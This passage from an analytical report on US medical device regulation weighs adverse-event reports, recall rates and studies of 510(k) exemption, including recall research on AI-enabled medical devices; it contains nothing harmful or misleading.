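After 10,000 uses without an event, the event rate is probably no higher than 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

This bound holds only if every event would have been noticed and reported. If people recognise and report only a fraction f of events, the bound becomes 3/(f × n). If f is 5%, the bound after 10,000 uses is 0.6%, twenty times as high as with complete reporting, and about 60 events could have happened without a single report. If f is 0.5%, the Australian estimate, the bound is 6%.

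Very heavy use can make up for poor reporting. After 100 million uses, zero reports would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 6 in a million, even if only 0.5% of errors were reported. But this calculation requires a believable estimate of the reporting rate, which may be close to zero for errors that no individual doctor could recognise. The uses also have to be independent. If a program fails only on images from one model of scanner, 10,000 successful uses at hospitals without that scanner provide no evidence about the failure.

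### The 2021 proposal to exempt 84 device types

In January 2021, the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, proposed exempting 84 device types from premarket review based on low report counts. Of these, 83 were class II and one was unclassified. The department also exempted seven types of medical glove immediately. Covington's *HHS Publishes Notice Exempting Devices from Premarket Review* (2021), a law firm's summary, notes that this happened on the final Friday of the Trump administration.

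The department started with 221 device types for which the FDA had relaxed some rules during the pandemic, 184 of which normally needed a 510(k). It looked up each one's product code in MAUDE and counted the reports from November 2010 to November 2020, before and after the pandemic emergency began. In its notice, the department called this a "unique opportunity" to compare periods with and without premarket review.

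Thirty-five types had no reports in the ten years. One was a glove, and the department proposed to exempt the other 34. These included a ventilator for home use, fetal heart monitors, and ten types of software for acquiring or analysing radiology images. Some of this software marks possible cancers or detects fractures, and some flags the scans a radiologist should look at first. The department also proposed to exempt another 50 types that had reports, none of which were filed as deaths.

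Some of the zeros were weak evidence. According to Covington, the FDA created the category for AI that guides image-taking on February 7, 2020, so the ten-year search covered less than ten months of the category's existence. The comparison before and after the emergency was also weak. The department found 43 types that had no reports after the emergency began but 637 in total before it, or about 1.5 per type per year. At that rate, a type would go eight to ten months without a report about a third of the time by chance alone.

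Many of the FDA's pandemic policies, like the one on ventilators, only allowed changes to devices that the agency had already cleared. A permanent exemption would let new AI products skip review. An absence of complaints about changes to cleared devices is poor evidence about those new products.

The department and the FDA withdrew the proposal in April 2021, under the next administration. They found no evidence that anyone had consulted the FDA or told it about the plan. The FDA's main statistical objection was that the department had no denominator, so a low count of adverse-event reports might only mean that few devices were on the market.

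The agency also objected to judging 50 device types on deaths alone. One type had no reports filed as deaths, but 52 filed as injuries and 13 as malfunctions. Whoever submits a report chooses which of these to file it as, so even a count of zero deaths might be wrong. The home ventilator was a particularly odd candidate for exemption because it can support or sustain life.

Even a perfect count of injuries would not have measured effectiveness, which the law also requires the FDA to consider. Inaccurate readings from an electrocardiograph or a seizure monitor can lead doctors to make bad decisions without anyone reporting the device. This objection probably applies even more strongly to the imaging software. The department had also ignored recalls and the four factors that the FDA normally uses. Its notice contained so many wrong product codes and descriptions that readers couldn't always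 tell which devices it would exempt. At one point the department justified the exemptions by citing a lack of "non-death-related" reports, the opposite of what it meant.

Several companies that might have saved money opposed the plan. MedTech Dive reported objections from Baxter and from Pear Therapeutics, a digital-health company that said the proposal "endangers public health". Their opposition isn't conclusive because, as the department had argued, a company that has already paid for clearance benefits if its competitors have to pay too. Three radiology societies also objected to exempting imaging software, which their members would have had to use.

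The department had a better case for the gloves. It read all 98 reports about five of the glove types and found that more than half concerned holes, discoloration or debris, and none involved a death. Users can see a torn glove, and hospitals use gloves in enormous numbers, so a small number of reports is much better evidence of low risk than it would be for a program that reads scans. Even so, the department and the FDA said in April that they believed the glove exemptions should be reversed.

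### What recalls add

The FDA routinely looks at recalls when it considers an exemption, and they avoid some of the problems with MAUDE. A recall means that somebody has investigated the product and decided it needs fixing, and that FDA officials have assessed the danger. A maker can also recall a device before it hurts anyone. Recall rates are easier to calculate because the denominator is the number of products on sale, not how often people used them. A software bug that affects 500 hospitals might produce 500 reports or none, but it should lead to one recall if the maker finds it.

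A maker may never find a bug in its program, especially if the bug only makes the program miss more tumours. Makers also don't have to report a change that improves performance without reducing a health risk. Companies might differ on whether retraining a model to catch more tumours is an improvement or a correction.

Recalls also differ in scope and severity, so they are not all equally informative. One may cover a single batch and another every unit ever sold. In GAO's data, orthopaedic devices had more recalls than anaesthesiology devices (500 versus 261) but far fewer in class I, the most serious category (2 versus 93).

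An increase in recalls can be good news, because it can mean that manufacturers are catching more of their defective products. If two device types each have 20 defective products, and the makers of one recall 15 while the makers of the other recall 3, the type with more recalls has fewer defective products left in use. The FDA's *Medical Device Recall Report* (2014) covers 2003 to 2012, when annual recalls rose by 97%. The agency attributed the increase to "increased awareness prompted by targeted interactions" with manufacturers, as quoted in Infection Control Today. According to Mondaq's summary, many recalls came from companies that had become more cautious after the FDA cited them for violating the recall rules. This explanation is plausible, but it is also the one that reflects best on the FDA.

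The FDA was less positive about a more recent increase in class I recalls. Anne Reid, an FDA official, told a 2026 conference that they had risen by 232% between 2020 and 2025, according to RAPS. Reid welcomed companies' willingness to find and report problems but said of the totals, "I don't like these numbers and I never will". GAO found that class I recalls made up a fairly steady share of all recalls from 2020 to 2024, so either much of the increase came later or the two counts differ. If better surveillance were the main cause, makers should be finding defects sooner after sale and after fewer injuries. Injuries should be rising along with recalls if devices were getting worse, but MAUDE is a poor source for checking this.

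## Recalls of devices that had lighter review

Critics of the FDA's device categories often argue that the categories treat dangerous devices as safe, because devices that had light review account for most of the recalls over serious faults, and stricter review would have caught those faults. The conclusion depends on both claims. The first is fairly easy to check, but the second is much harder because the stricter review never took place.

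Nearly all the research compares 510(k) clearance, the lighter kind of review, with premarket approval (PMA). It is therefore better evidence of how the FDA sorts devices between two kinds of review than of how it chooses which devices to exempt, though a few findings are directly about exemptions.

### Counting serious recalls

In *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011) checked how the devices in the 113 recalls that the FDA had judged most dangerous from 2005 to 2009 had reached the market. Eighty of the devices (71%) had 510(k) clearance, 21 (19%) had premarket approval, and 8 (7%) were exempt from review. When Zuckerman (2011) described the study to the US Senate, she gave the main figure as "more than 3 out of 4", which is roughly the share of 510(k) and exempt devices combined.

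According to *Report Blames Speedy FDA Clearance for Medical Device Recalls*, a news account of the study, the team complained that the FDA judges a device's risk by very different standards before approval and at a recall. The standards do differ, partly for good reason. A device's class reflects the risk of the whole type, while a recall's class reflects the risk of one fault. For example, a contaminated batch can make a low-risk device deadly without showing that the type belonged in a higher class.

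The 71% should also be compared with the share of FDA-reviewed devices that go through 510(k), which is about 99%. If the review route made no difference, 510(k) devices would have accounted for about 99% of the serious recalls among reviewed devices, but they accounted for 79% (80 of 101). Devices with premarket approval accounted for the other 21%, although they were only about 1% of reviewed devices.

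Exempt devices did better still. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* (Kramer, Xu and Kesselheim, 2012), a systematic review, put the exempt share of newly marketed US devices at about two-thirds. If that is roughly right for the devices in use at the time, a reviewed device was about 25 times as likely as an exempt one to have a recall of the most serious class. The comparison is crude, and exempt devices probably attract less scrutiny, but under-reporting would have to be far worse for them than for reviewed devices to explain a gap this large. A low average can still hide a dangerous type of device, such as internal surgical staplers, which were still exempt in those years.

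The class III devices in the study are better evidence of misplaced risk. Class III devices are supposed to get premarket approval, but they made up 13 of the 80 510(k) devices with serious recalls, or 16%. From 2003 to 2007, the FDA cleared 228 class III devices and nearly 12,000 class I and II devices through 510(k), according to GAO figures cited by Kramer and colleagues, so class III devices were only about 2% of clearances. The periods don't match exactly, but that is unlikely to explain an eightfold excess. The FDA had correctly classified these devices as high-risk but still gave them the lighter review.

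### Recall rates by route

In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) supplied the missing denominators by listing all 28,556 devices that the FDA cleared or approved from 2008 to 2017. They followed these devices to the end of 2019. Their main analysis measured the time to each device's first recall, so older devices didn't look worse just because they had been on sale longer, and a device recalled several times counted only once.

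| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| At least one class I recall (the most serious) | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

As in the older studies, nearly all the recalled devices (97%) had come through 510(k). But at any given time after reaching the market, PMA devices were 2.7 times as likely as 510(k) devices to have their first recall. For class I recalls this hazard ratio was 7.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 to 12.1. The interval is wide because only 16 PMA devices had such a recall.

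Dubin and colleagues tested the hypothesis that 510(k) devices are riskier and rejected it. Devices that went through premarket approval (PMA) had more recalls, which is what one would expect if the FDA usually sends the more dangerous devices to the stricter review. For example, it sends pacemakers to PMA and powered wheelchairs to 510(k) because pacemakers are more dangerous. If it had sorted devices at random, both groups would have started out equally risky, and stricter review should have left the PMA group with fewer recalls. The additional recalls therefore don't mean that PMA makes devices worse.

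The result can't show how much either review achieves. The relationship is

remaining risk = original risk × (1 − share of faults that review catches)

and recall data give only the remaining risk. Suppose that 12% of PMA devices would have had a class I recall without review, and that review catches half of these faults. The remaining risk is 6%, close to the figure in the table. It would also be 6% if the original risk were 6% and review caught nothing. To test whether stricter review would have helped 510(k) devices, one has to know which of these is closer to the truth.

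Differences in monitoring may also explain some of the gap. PMA devices are more often subject to studies and surveillance after approval, so their makers have more chances to find faults.

Another problem is how devices are counted. When the maker of a 510(k) device changes it significantly, it files a new 510(k), and the changed version counts as a new device. The maker of a PMA device files a supplement instead, and the FDA lists any later recall under the original approval. Dubin and colleagues followed the FDA's practice and counted only original approvals, so each of their 310 PMA devices may cover many versions. They cite studies in which the median number of supplements per device ranged from 6.5 to 50. Dividing the 5.2% class I recall rate for PMA devices by 7.5 (the original plus 6.5 supplements) gives about 0.7%, slightly below the 510(k) rate. This overcorrects, because some supplements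 only change a label, but the true ratio of PMA to 510(k) recall rates is probably well below 7.3.

The changes themselves seem to affect recall risk. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, a later analysis of PMA devices, reports that each extra supplement per year was associated with a 32% higher risk of a class I recall.

Counting every supplement as a separate device can reverse the result. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices* (Pellerin, Adamson and Janney, 2020) describes earlier research on 20 companies that counted 8,202 devices with 510(k) clearance and 7,789 with premarket approval (PMA). By that count, 510(k) devices had 11.5 times the recall rate of PMA devices. Dubin and colleagues found only 310 original approvals from all companies in ten years, and suspect that the earlier count included supplements.

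Pellerin and colleagues may have had the same problem. They found that 89% of 300 recalled knee implants had come through 510(k), and in their abstract they use this as evidence against 510(k). But they also found that 86.3% of all orthopaedic devices had come through 510(k), and they concede that the difference is too small to support the claim. Their count included 925 orthopaedic devices with premarket approval, while Dubin and colleagues found only 24 over nearly the same period. If the count were 24, about 99.6% of orthopaedic devices would have come through 510(k), and the 89% share among recalled knee implants would be lower than the share among all orthopaedic devices.

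Radiology, which has most of the AI-enabled devices, was the only specialty with a significantly higher recall risk than orthopaedics (16.1% of devices recalled, compared with 10.7%). But only 6 of the 3,577 radiology devices had a class I recall, so most of the recalls were for faults that the FDA considered less dangerous.

### Whether stricter review would have caught the faults

A reviewer can't catch a fault that arises after the review. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) lists some typical recalls of 510(k) devices. In one, a packaging machine had made holes in the wrapping of sutures, affecting nearly 288,000 units. Reviewing the design before sale would not have prevented that. Another recall involved a bone putty that could catch fire if an electrosurgical tool touched it, and a demanding reviewer might well have asked for a test of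 that risk.

Kramer and colleagues cite an analysis by the Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, of recalls from 2005 to 2010. It attributed about half of them to deficiencies in design before sale, 29% to manufacturing and 6% to labelling. Stricter review might therefore have prevented the recalls caused by design, and perhaps some of those caused by manufacturing, because premarket approval includes inspections.

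However, premarket approval also misses design faults. In the later analysis of PMA devices, design caused 23 of the 43 class I recalls (53%), the most serious kind. Some of these faults may have entered with a supplement, which gets less scrutiny than an original application, but with a share this high it is hard to argue that stricter review reliably catches bad designs.

The clinical evidence behind premarket approval helps explain this. Kramer and colleagues describe a review of 123 studies supporting 78 approved cardiovascular devices. Only 27% of the studies were randomised, the average study enrolled 308 patients, and about two-thirds of the applications rested on a single study. If none of 308 patients suffers a particular failure, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/308, or 1%. A study of that size could easily miss a failure that kills one patient in 500, which could still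 cause a class I recall once 100,000 people have the device.

Rita Redberg, a cardiologist and prominent critic of 510(k), made a similar point in UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013). She wanted randomised trials for high-risk devices, and noted that even premarket approval doesn't always require them. The FDA's stricter review is therefore less likely than an ideal one to have caught the faults. Stricter review would most plausibly have caught faults that are common and show up quickly.

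### A hip implant with 95 ancestors

The best-documented case for stricter review is DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that moves against a metal cup. It received 510(k) clearance in July 2008 without a clinical study. Two months later, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons had to replace an unusually high number of these hips. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales put the five-year replacement rate at about 13%, more than four times the rate for all artificial hips. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

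*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the devices on which the ASR XL hip implant's clearance rested. The ASR XL was found substantially equivalent to earlier devices, called predicates, which were equivalent to still earlier ones, in a chain that went back through 95 devices and more than five decades. The chain included 52 different cups and 15 different heads and sleeves. A finding of substantial equivalence means only that the new device is no less safe and effective than its predicate, and many predicates in such chains were never assessed for safety and effectiveness. Surgeons had stopped using some predicates because they worked badly.

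Small differences can add up along such a chain. As an invented example, suppose that 3% of patients with the first hip need a replacement within five years, and that each new design is 11% more likely to fail than the one before. The second design fails in 3.3% of patients. A trial would need more than 40,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, so it would be reasonable to call the two designs equivalent. After 14 steps, though, the failure rate is 13%. A trial comparing the last hip with the first would need only about 110 patients in each group, followed for five years.

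The real chain also branched, since a maker can cite different predicates for different parts of a device. A new combination can therefore pass without anyone having tested the parts together. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, adds that loose definitions of "intended use" have let the FDA clear significantly altered and even novel devices as equivalent to established ones.

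DePuy had also made a version for resurfacing the hip, with the same metal-on-metal joint. The FDA considered resurfacing a new technique with no suitable predicate, so this version needed premarket approval. In August 2009 the agency told DePuy that its evidence of safety and effectiveness was inadequate, and it never approved the device. This is about as close as one gets to the same product going through both routes, and it supports the claim that stricter review would have caught the fault. But the Australian registry had issued its first warning almost a year earlier, so these reviewers could have known more than those who cleared the ASR XL.

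The metal-on-metal hip case is weaker evidence that the FDA's categories misplace risk, because the hips were already in class III. Congress had let class III device types sold before 1976 use 510(k) until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. At the end of 2012, the FDA still hadn't done either for 19 types. It had put the hips in the right class, but for more than 35 years it didn't apply the review meant for that class.

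A recalled ancestor is also weaker evidence of a problem with a new device than it sounds. *The Interconnected Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval* covers 2,118 hip devices authorised from 1976 to 2020. Of 51 recent devices, 32 (63%) traced back, directly or indirectly, to a predicate that its maker had recalled because of its design. Yet makers had recalled only 34 of the 2,118 devices (1.6%) for that reason. A device with 60 ancestors picked at random would have a 62% chance of including at least one of the 34. In chains as complex as the ASR XL's, a recalled ancestor is close to normal, and the recall may have nothing to do with the part that the new device borrowed.

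### Signs of risk within the lighter track

A device's immediate predicates are more informative. In *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart and colleagues (2023) used a text-extraction program to find the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. By the end of 2020, makers had recalled 4,007 of the devices (11.4%) in one of the two most serious recall classes. Devices that cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to have had such a recall than devices whose predicates had none (95% confidence interval, 2.8 to 15.8 points). Dhawan and colleagues cite other research with a similar finding for recalled predicates.

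The number and age of the predicates mattered less. Devices had an average of 2.6 predicates, and the newest was 3.6 years old on average. A one-standard-deviation increase in the number of predicates was associated with a recall probability 1.25 percentage points higher, while the same increase in the newest predicate's age was associated with one 0.78 points lower. The age result is consistent with the idea that long experience with a device makes the next one safer, and with the FDA's preference for exempting devices whose characteristics are well established.

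These are associations, and Everhart and colleagues call the study exploratory. A device may share a maker, a factory or a difficult medical purpose with its recalled predicate, and any of these could cause the second recall. Also, only 0.8% of the devices, about 280, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Even if 21% of those devices were recalled, they would make up only about 60 of the 4,007 recalled devices. A regulator also can't use predicate recalls to monitor exempt devices, because their makers don't submit lists of predicates.

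The medical purpose of a device is easier to see. Dhawan and colleagues divided 3,194 510(k)-cleared plastic-surgery devices into eight groups. Makers had recalled 6.2% of them, compared with 11.4% of other 510(k) devices, so plastic surgery as a whole looks fairly safe. But the rate ranged from 4.1% for lasers and similar equipment to 14.6% for implants and fixation devices, with surgical mesh and tissue grafts at 10.8%. After adjusting for time on the market, implants had 3.6 times the recall hazard of lasers. That ratio is uncertain because there were only 41 implants, six of them recalled. The general pattern is more believable because devices in the riskier groups mostly stay in the body or in contact with an open wound.

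As with surgical staplers, the average risk is acceptable, but a recognisable group of devices has much higher risk. The findings support the claim that the FDA's categories are too coarse in places, and they suggest where to divide them. They don't show that the riskier groups needed premarket approval. Counting recalled devices also gives the same weight to a recall of two lasers with a missing danger symbol as to a recall of about 4 million tissue expanders over a link to lymphoma.

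Serious harm may not lead to a class I recall, the most serious kind, or to any recall. Dubin and colleagues think the ASR XL did more damage to public health than a surgical stapler cleared in the same year, but they point out that the ASR XL recall was class II and the stapler recall was class I. The maker of Essure, a sterilisation implant that raised major safety concerns, took it off the market without a formal recall.

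### Device types that moved to a lower class

The FDA sometimes moves a device type to another class, which lets researchers study what review achieves by comparing the same kind of device under stricter and lighter rules. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025), an economist's study, examines two sets of such moves. In one, the agency moved 12 types, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, from class III to class II, so makers needed a 510(k) instead of premarket approval. The other set tests exemption directly, because the agency dropped the 510(k) requirement when it moved 56 types, including ventilator tubing, from class II to class I in 1996 and 1998.

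Rogers used difference-in-differences. For each device type that moved, this method takes the change in an outcome such as hospitalisations per year and subtracts the change over the same period in similar types that didn't move, which removes trends that affected both groups. It works if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the move, and Rogers found no sign that their trends had diverged beforehand.

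Lighter rules brought in many more products and companies. After device types moved from class III to class II, submissions of new devices rose from about one to about four per type per year, and the yearly number of first-time entrants rose sevenfold from a very low base. Patent filings more than doubled. After device types moved from class II to class I, 72% more new firms filed patents, and the price of medical procedures that used the devices fell by roughly 30%. The exemption test should count the loss of these gains as a drawback of review.

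The safety results differed between the two kinds of move. The table gives Rogers's preferred estimates, which use matched device types as the comparison group.

| Reports per device type per year | Class III to II: before | Class III to II: change | Class II to I: before | Class II to I: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalisations | 0.25 | +2.97 | 0.14 | −1.77 |
| Deaths | 0.08 | +0.89 | 0.21 | −0.43 |
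| Life-threatening events | 0.07 | +0.67 | 0.07 | −0.65 |

Only the two hospitalisation figures are statistically significant at the 5% level. Rogers concludes that severe events did not increase after moves from class III to II, because the results were inconsistent and the combined estimate was not significant. That conclusion seems a little generous, since hospitalisations rose by about three a year from about 0.25 a year, and two other comparison groups gave almost the same increase, though with more uncertainty. The number of new products had also roughly quadrupled, so more people may simply have been using the devices. Rogers could link only 3 of the 12 types to data on medical procedures, too few to calculate a rate per use. The result is compatible with clinical review having prevented some injuries, but it doesn't establish this.

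The declines after moves from class II to I are more surprising. The estimated fall in hospitalisations, 1.77, is larger than the starting number, 0.14, because it is measured relative to the comparison types, where reports increased much more than in the exempted types. Reports were increasing everywhere because MAUDE began to include manufacturers' reports in 1996, the year of many of the moves.

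Matthew Fiedler, a health economist at the Brookings Institution, raised this problem in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, his slides on an earlier version of the paper. He argues that two groups can look alike while the database is nearly empty and then diverge as it fills up, even if the policy had no effect. He also asks why the FDA had originally put the exempted types and their supposed matches in different classes.

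Rogers has since added several checks that make a pure reporting artefact less likely. Serious reports from people other than manufacturers also fell, although the rules for those reports didn't change in 1996. Reports per procedure also fell for 15 device types that Rogers could link to procedures. Starting around seven years after the move, recalls of the exempted types dropped to about half the rate of the comparison types. But the recall data begin only in 2000, so nobody can tell whether the two groups had similar recall rates before the exemption.

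### Lawsuits in place of review

Rogers attributes the greater safety of exempt devices to legal liability. In the 1990s, a company with 510(k) clearance could often defend itself in court by showing that it had complied with the FDA's requirements. Exemption removed this defence, so a company that expected to pay for injuries had more reason to prevent them, possibly more than the 510(k) process had given it.

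If this theory is right, large companies should respond more, because a small one can escape the largest damages through bankruptcy. Rogers found that large companies became much more likely to file patents that mention safety, and that serious events fell less among small companies. A mention of safety in a patent is a weak measure of actual safety, but the difference between large and small companies is in the predicted direction.

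A more useful test came in 2015, when the FDA dropped the 510(k) requirement for more than 200 class II device types. Court decisions had already removed the legal defence for most of them, so the exemption barely changed their makers' liability. Rogers found no significant change in deaths, hospitalisations or life-threatening events, and no meaningful change in recalls for up to eight years.

This is probably the best available evidence on exemptions. It is unaffected by the 1996 change in MAUDE, covers many more device types, and separates the effect of review from that of liability. It weakens the claim that 510(k) review was catching many serious faults in these types. Small effects could still have gone undetected, because serious events are rare and many people don't report them. The FDA also chose types that it believed were safe to exempt, so the result supports its judgement about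 those types but is weak evidence of what would happen if it exempted the rest.

A device type's age also seems to matter. Rogers compared the share of reports that were serious before and after each move to a lower class, and estimated that the move stopped raising this share once a type was about 30 years old (for class III to II) or 63 years old (for class II to I). These thresholds are rough, and when Rogers used the number of serious events instead, the relationship with age for moves from class II to I was statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the reasoning behind them is sound. Engineers and regulators learn how a product fails by watching it fail, and standards can then replace some of the review. Most AI-enabled devices are far newer than either threshold, so by this reasoning most AI device types are poor candidates for early exemption.

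### Device types that moved to stricter review

The FDA has also tightened the rules for device types that proved dangerous. It eventually stopped allowing metal-on-metal hips through 510(k). The regulation for one common type, as reproduced by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, required makers to file for premarket approval by May 18, 2016, nearly eight years after the Australian registry's first report on the ASR XL. The FDA took even longer, about three decades, to tighten the rules for internal staplers.

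These cases show that dangerous types of device can stay on a lighter track for a long time, but they are poor evidence on whether stricter review makes devices safer. Surgeons may abandon a device after bad publicity, and makers may withdraw it instead of paying for trials, so injuries could fall even if the new review caught no unsafe devices. The FDA also tends to act after an unusually bad period, and some improvement would often follow by chance. When it exempts types with unusually clean records, some will look worse later because their earlier records were lucky.

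In a fair comparison, a device type's past record would not affect how strictly it was reviewed. Rogers considered comparing types just above and just below the cutoff in the FDA's internal risk score, which would have been nearly as good as random assignment, but too few types were close to the cutoff. The FDA could instead choose a pool of borderline types and exempt half of them by lottery. Both halves would need the same reporting duties and the same independent count of uses and injuries. To detect a doubling of the nine-year risk of a class I recall, from 0.9% to 1.8%, the FDA would need about 2,600 devices in each half. The two halves together would equal less than two years' worth of clearances, although the number needed in practice would be higher because devices of the same type tend to share faults. The result would also take nine years.

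A random audit would be quicker. Each year the FDA could pick some exempt products at random, ask their makers for the evidence that a 510(k) would have required, and count how many it would have refused or sent back for changes because of a serious fault. If it found none in 300 audits, the share of exempt products with a fault that review could catch would probably be below 1%. Unlike recall counts of any size, these audits can measure p × d in the exemption test, the chance that a product is hazardous multiplied by the chance that review would catch the hazard.

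## Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Most recall research covers medical devices of every kind, but two recent studies cover only devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled products. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) linked 60 of 950 devices to recalls. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 43 of 903. Both studies also examined whether devices without clinical testing had more recalls. If they do, a regulator could use the lack of testing as a warning sign before a device goes on sale.

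| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled at least once | 60 of 950 (6.3%) | 43 of 903 (4.8%) |
| End of recall data | November 2024 | August 2024 |
| Timing | 43% of recall events within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |
| Lack of clinical evidence | Odds ratio 2.8 (95% confidence interval, 1.6 to 4.7) | Hazard ratio 1.39 (95% credible interval, 0.84 to 3.52) |

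### How many devices, and how soon

Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault in software shared by three devices could count as three events. This partly explains why their 60 devices had 182 recall events. Ren and colleagues measured the time to each device's recall, using data that Windecker, Baj and colleagues compiled from FDA web pages for *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025).

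The dates explain only part of the difference in recalled devices. Lee and colleagues covered 47 more devices and about three more months of recalls, which seems too little to account for 17 more recalled devices. The teams probably also matched devices to recall records differently. A third count, in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), found 40 recalled devices among the 691 listed by July 2023. Those 40 had 113 recalls, 27 of them for a single device. All three counts start from the same FDA list, so they don't confirm each other independently.

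Many AI-enabled devices are new and have had less time to be recalled, so their recall rate of 5% or 6% is not directly comparable with the 11.4% that Dhawan and colleagues found for 510(k) devices outside plastic surgery. Lee and colleagues allowed for this with a survival analysis and estimated that 3.4% of AI-enabled devices have a first recall within one year, 6.5% within three and 8.2% within five. Dubin and colleagues estimated that 12.6% of all 510(k) devices are recalled within nine years. At a constant rate, that would be about 1.5% in the first year and 7% within five. AI-enabled devices therefore seem to be recalled about as often over five years as 510(k) devices in general, but sooner.

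Lee and colleagues say that 43% of recalls came in the first year after clearance, about double the figure for all 510(k) devices. Part of the difference could arise because many of the devices are new, since one cleared in 2023 could only have had early recalls by the end of 2024. But their survival estimates correct for this and still place about two-fifths of the first recalls within five years in the first year, compared with about one-fifth if recalls were spread evenly. The early cluster is therefore probably real. It may arise because review misses faults that appear as soon as hospitals use the product, or because software makers find and fix faults faster than makers of hip implants.

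### Clinical testing and recalls

Lee and colleagues used the FDA's public summaries to sort devices by whether their makers reported no clinical validation, a test on existing patient data, or a prospective trial. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the period of clearance and the medical specialty. Tinglong Dai, the study's senior author, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies was "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The study can't show this because it is observational, and devices that lack validation may differ in other ways that lead to recalls.

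Hardware is one likely difference, and Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for it. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with equipment, such as scanners, and 2.1% of standalone software. A scanner can overheat or break, and its maker may have less reason to run a clinical study than the maker of a program that looks for tumours.

Before Ren and colleagues adjusted their data, it showed a similar pattern to Lee and colleagues' data. Makers had recalled 2.6% of the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, 7.8% of the 218 that explicitly had none, and 7.2% of the 180 whose documents didn't say. Hardware alone could explain this difference only if about 57% of the devices without a study included hardware, compared with about 5% of the devices with one. That would be a very uneven split, so hardware probably isn't the whole explanation.

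After adjustment, devices with missing study information had only a 39% higher risk of recall than devices with a study (hazard ratio 1.39). The difference was similarly small for devices that explicitly had no study. For a typical radiology scanner with no reported safety problems, the model's estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a study and 4.9% without one.

The adjustment may have made the association look weaker than it is. The model also held constant the problems reported after each device went on sale. A fault that poor testing misses can lead to both the reports and the recall, so comparing only devices with the same reports hides some of the effect of poor testing. The model's starting assumption that most of its variables matter little also pulls weak associations towards zero. The true association could easily lie between the two studies' estimates.

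### What an interval that includes 1 allows one to say

Ren and colleagues' 95% credible interval for the hazard ratio runs from 0.84 to 3.52, where 1 would mean no difference in risk. If their model is right, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies between a 16% lower risk and a risk about three and a half times as high. The data favour a higher risk for devices with missing information but don't establish it. They also don't show that clinical studies make no difference, since most of the interval lies above 1 and its upper end is large.

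Ren and colleagues nonetheless report an association, because they had decided to report one whenever the probability of either a higher or a lower risk reached 80%. That leaves up to a one in five chance that the true association runs in the other direction or is absent. They also examined more than 30 variables. With a neutral starting assumption, this threshold would lead them to report an association for about 40% of the variables that had none, half of them in each direction. Their model discounts weak associations, which should reduce that share, but the result is still better treated as a hypothesis to test.

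*PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) describes a tool for predicting recalls. The tool's most influential predictor was the number of patients in a device's clinical trials. Its developers built it on Lee and colleagues' dataset, so this result is mostly a second analysis of the same devices rather than independent support for Lee and colleagues' findings.

The clinical studies in this research are often weak. Of the 505 that Windecker and colleagues found, only 12 were randomised and another 41 were prospective. At least 193 were retrospective, and the public documents for the other 259 didn't give the design. Lunde and colleagues found that only 3 of 1,357 authorised devices had been tested on outcomes that matter to patients. Among the 34 devices with registered trials, 28 had a trial whose main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another substitute for patients' health. Radiology had 1,059 devices and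 three such trials. The recall studies therefore mostly compare devices that had some test of accuracy with devices that had no reported test. Three devices are too few to show whether proper outcome trials reduce recalls.

### Why public companies have more recalls

Public companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recall events and 99% of the recalled units. Public companies' devices had 5.9 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval, 2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too quickly, but say the question needs more research.

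Sales volume seems at least as likely an explanation. Suppose two programs have the same fault, and each hospital using one has a 1% chance per year of noticing it. If ten hospitals use the first program, the chance that at least one notices within a year is about 10%. If 500 use the second, the chance is over 99%. The company with more customers will have more recalls even though its program is no worse.

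The number of units in each recall fits this explanation. Going by Lee and colleagues' totals, a public company's recall covered about 10,500 units on average, and a private company's about 1,500. Large companies also tend to have dedicated staff to investigate complaints and report to the FDA, and they probably sell more of the scanners and other equipment that makers recall most often. Investor pressure could still matter. Among recalled devices, 78% of those from established public companies and 97% of those from smaller public companies lacked validation, compared with 40% of those from private companies. Recalls per unit sold, or per scan, would help separate these explanations, but neither study had sales figures for unrecalled devices.

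### What was wrong with the recalled devices

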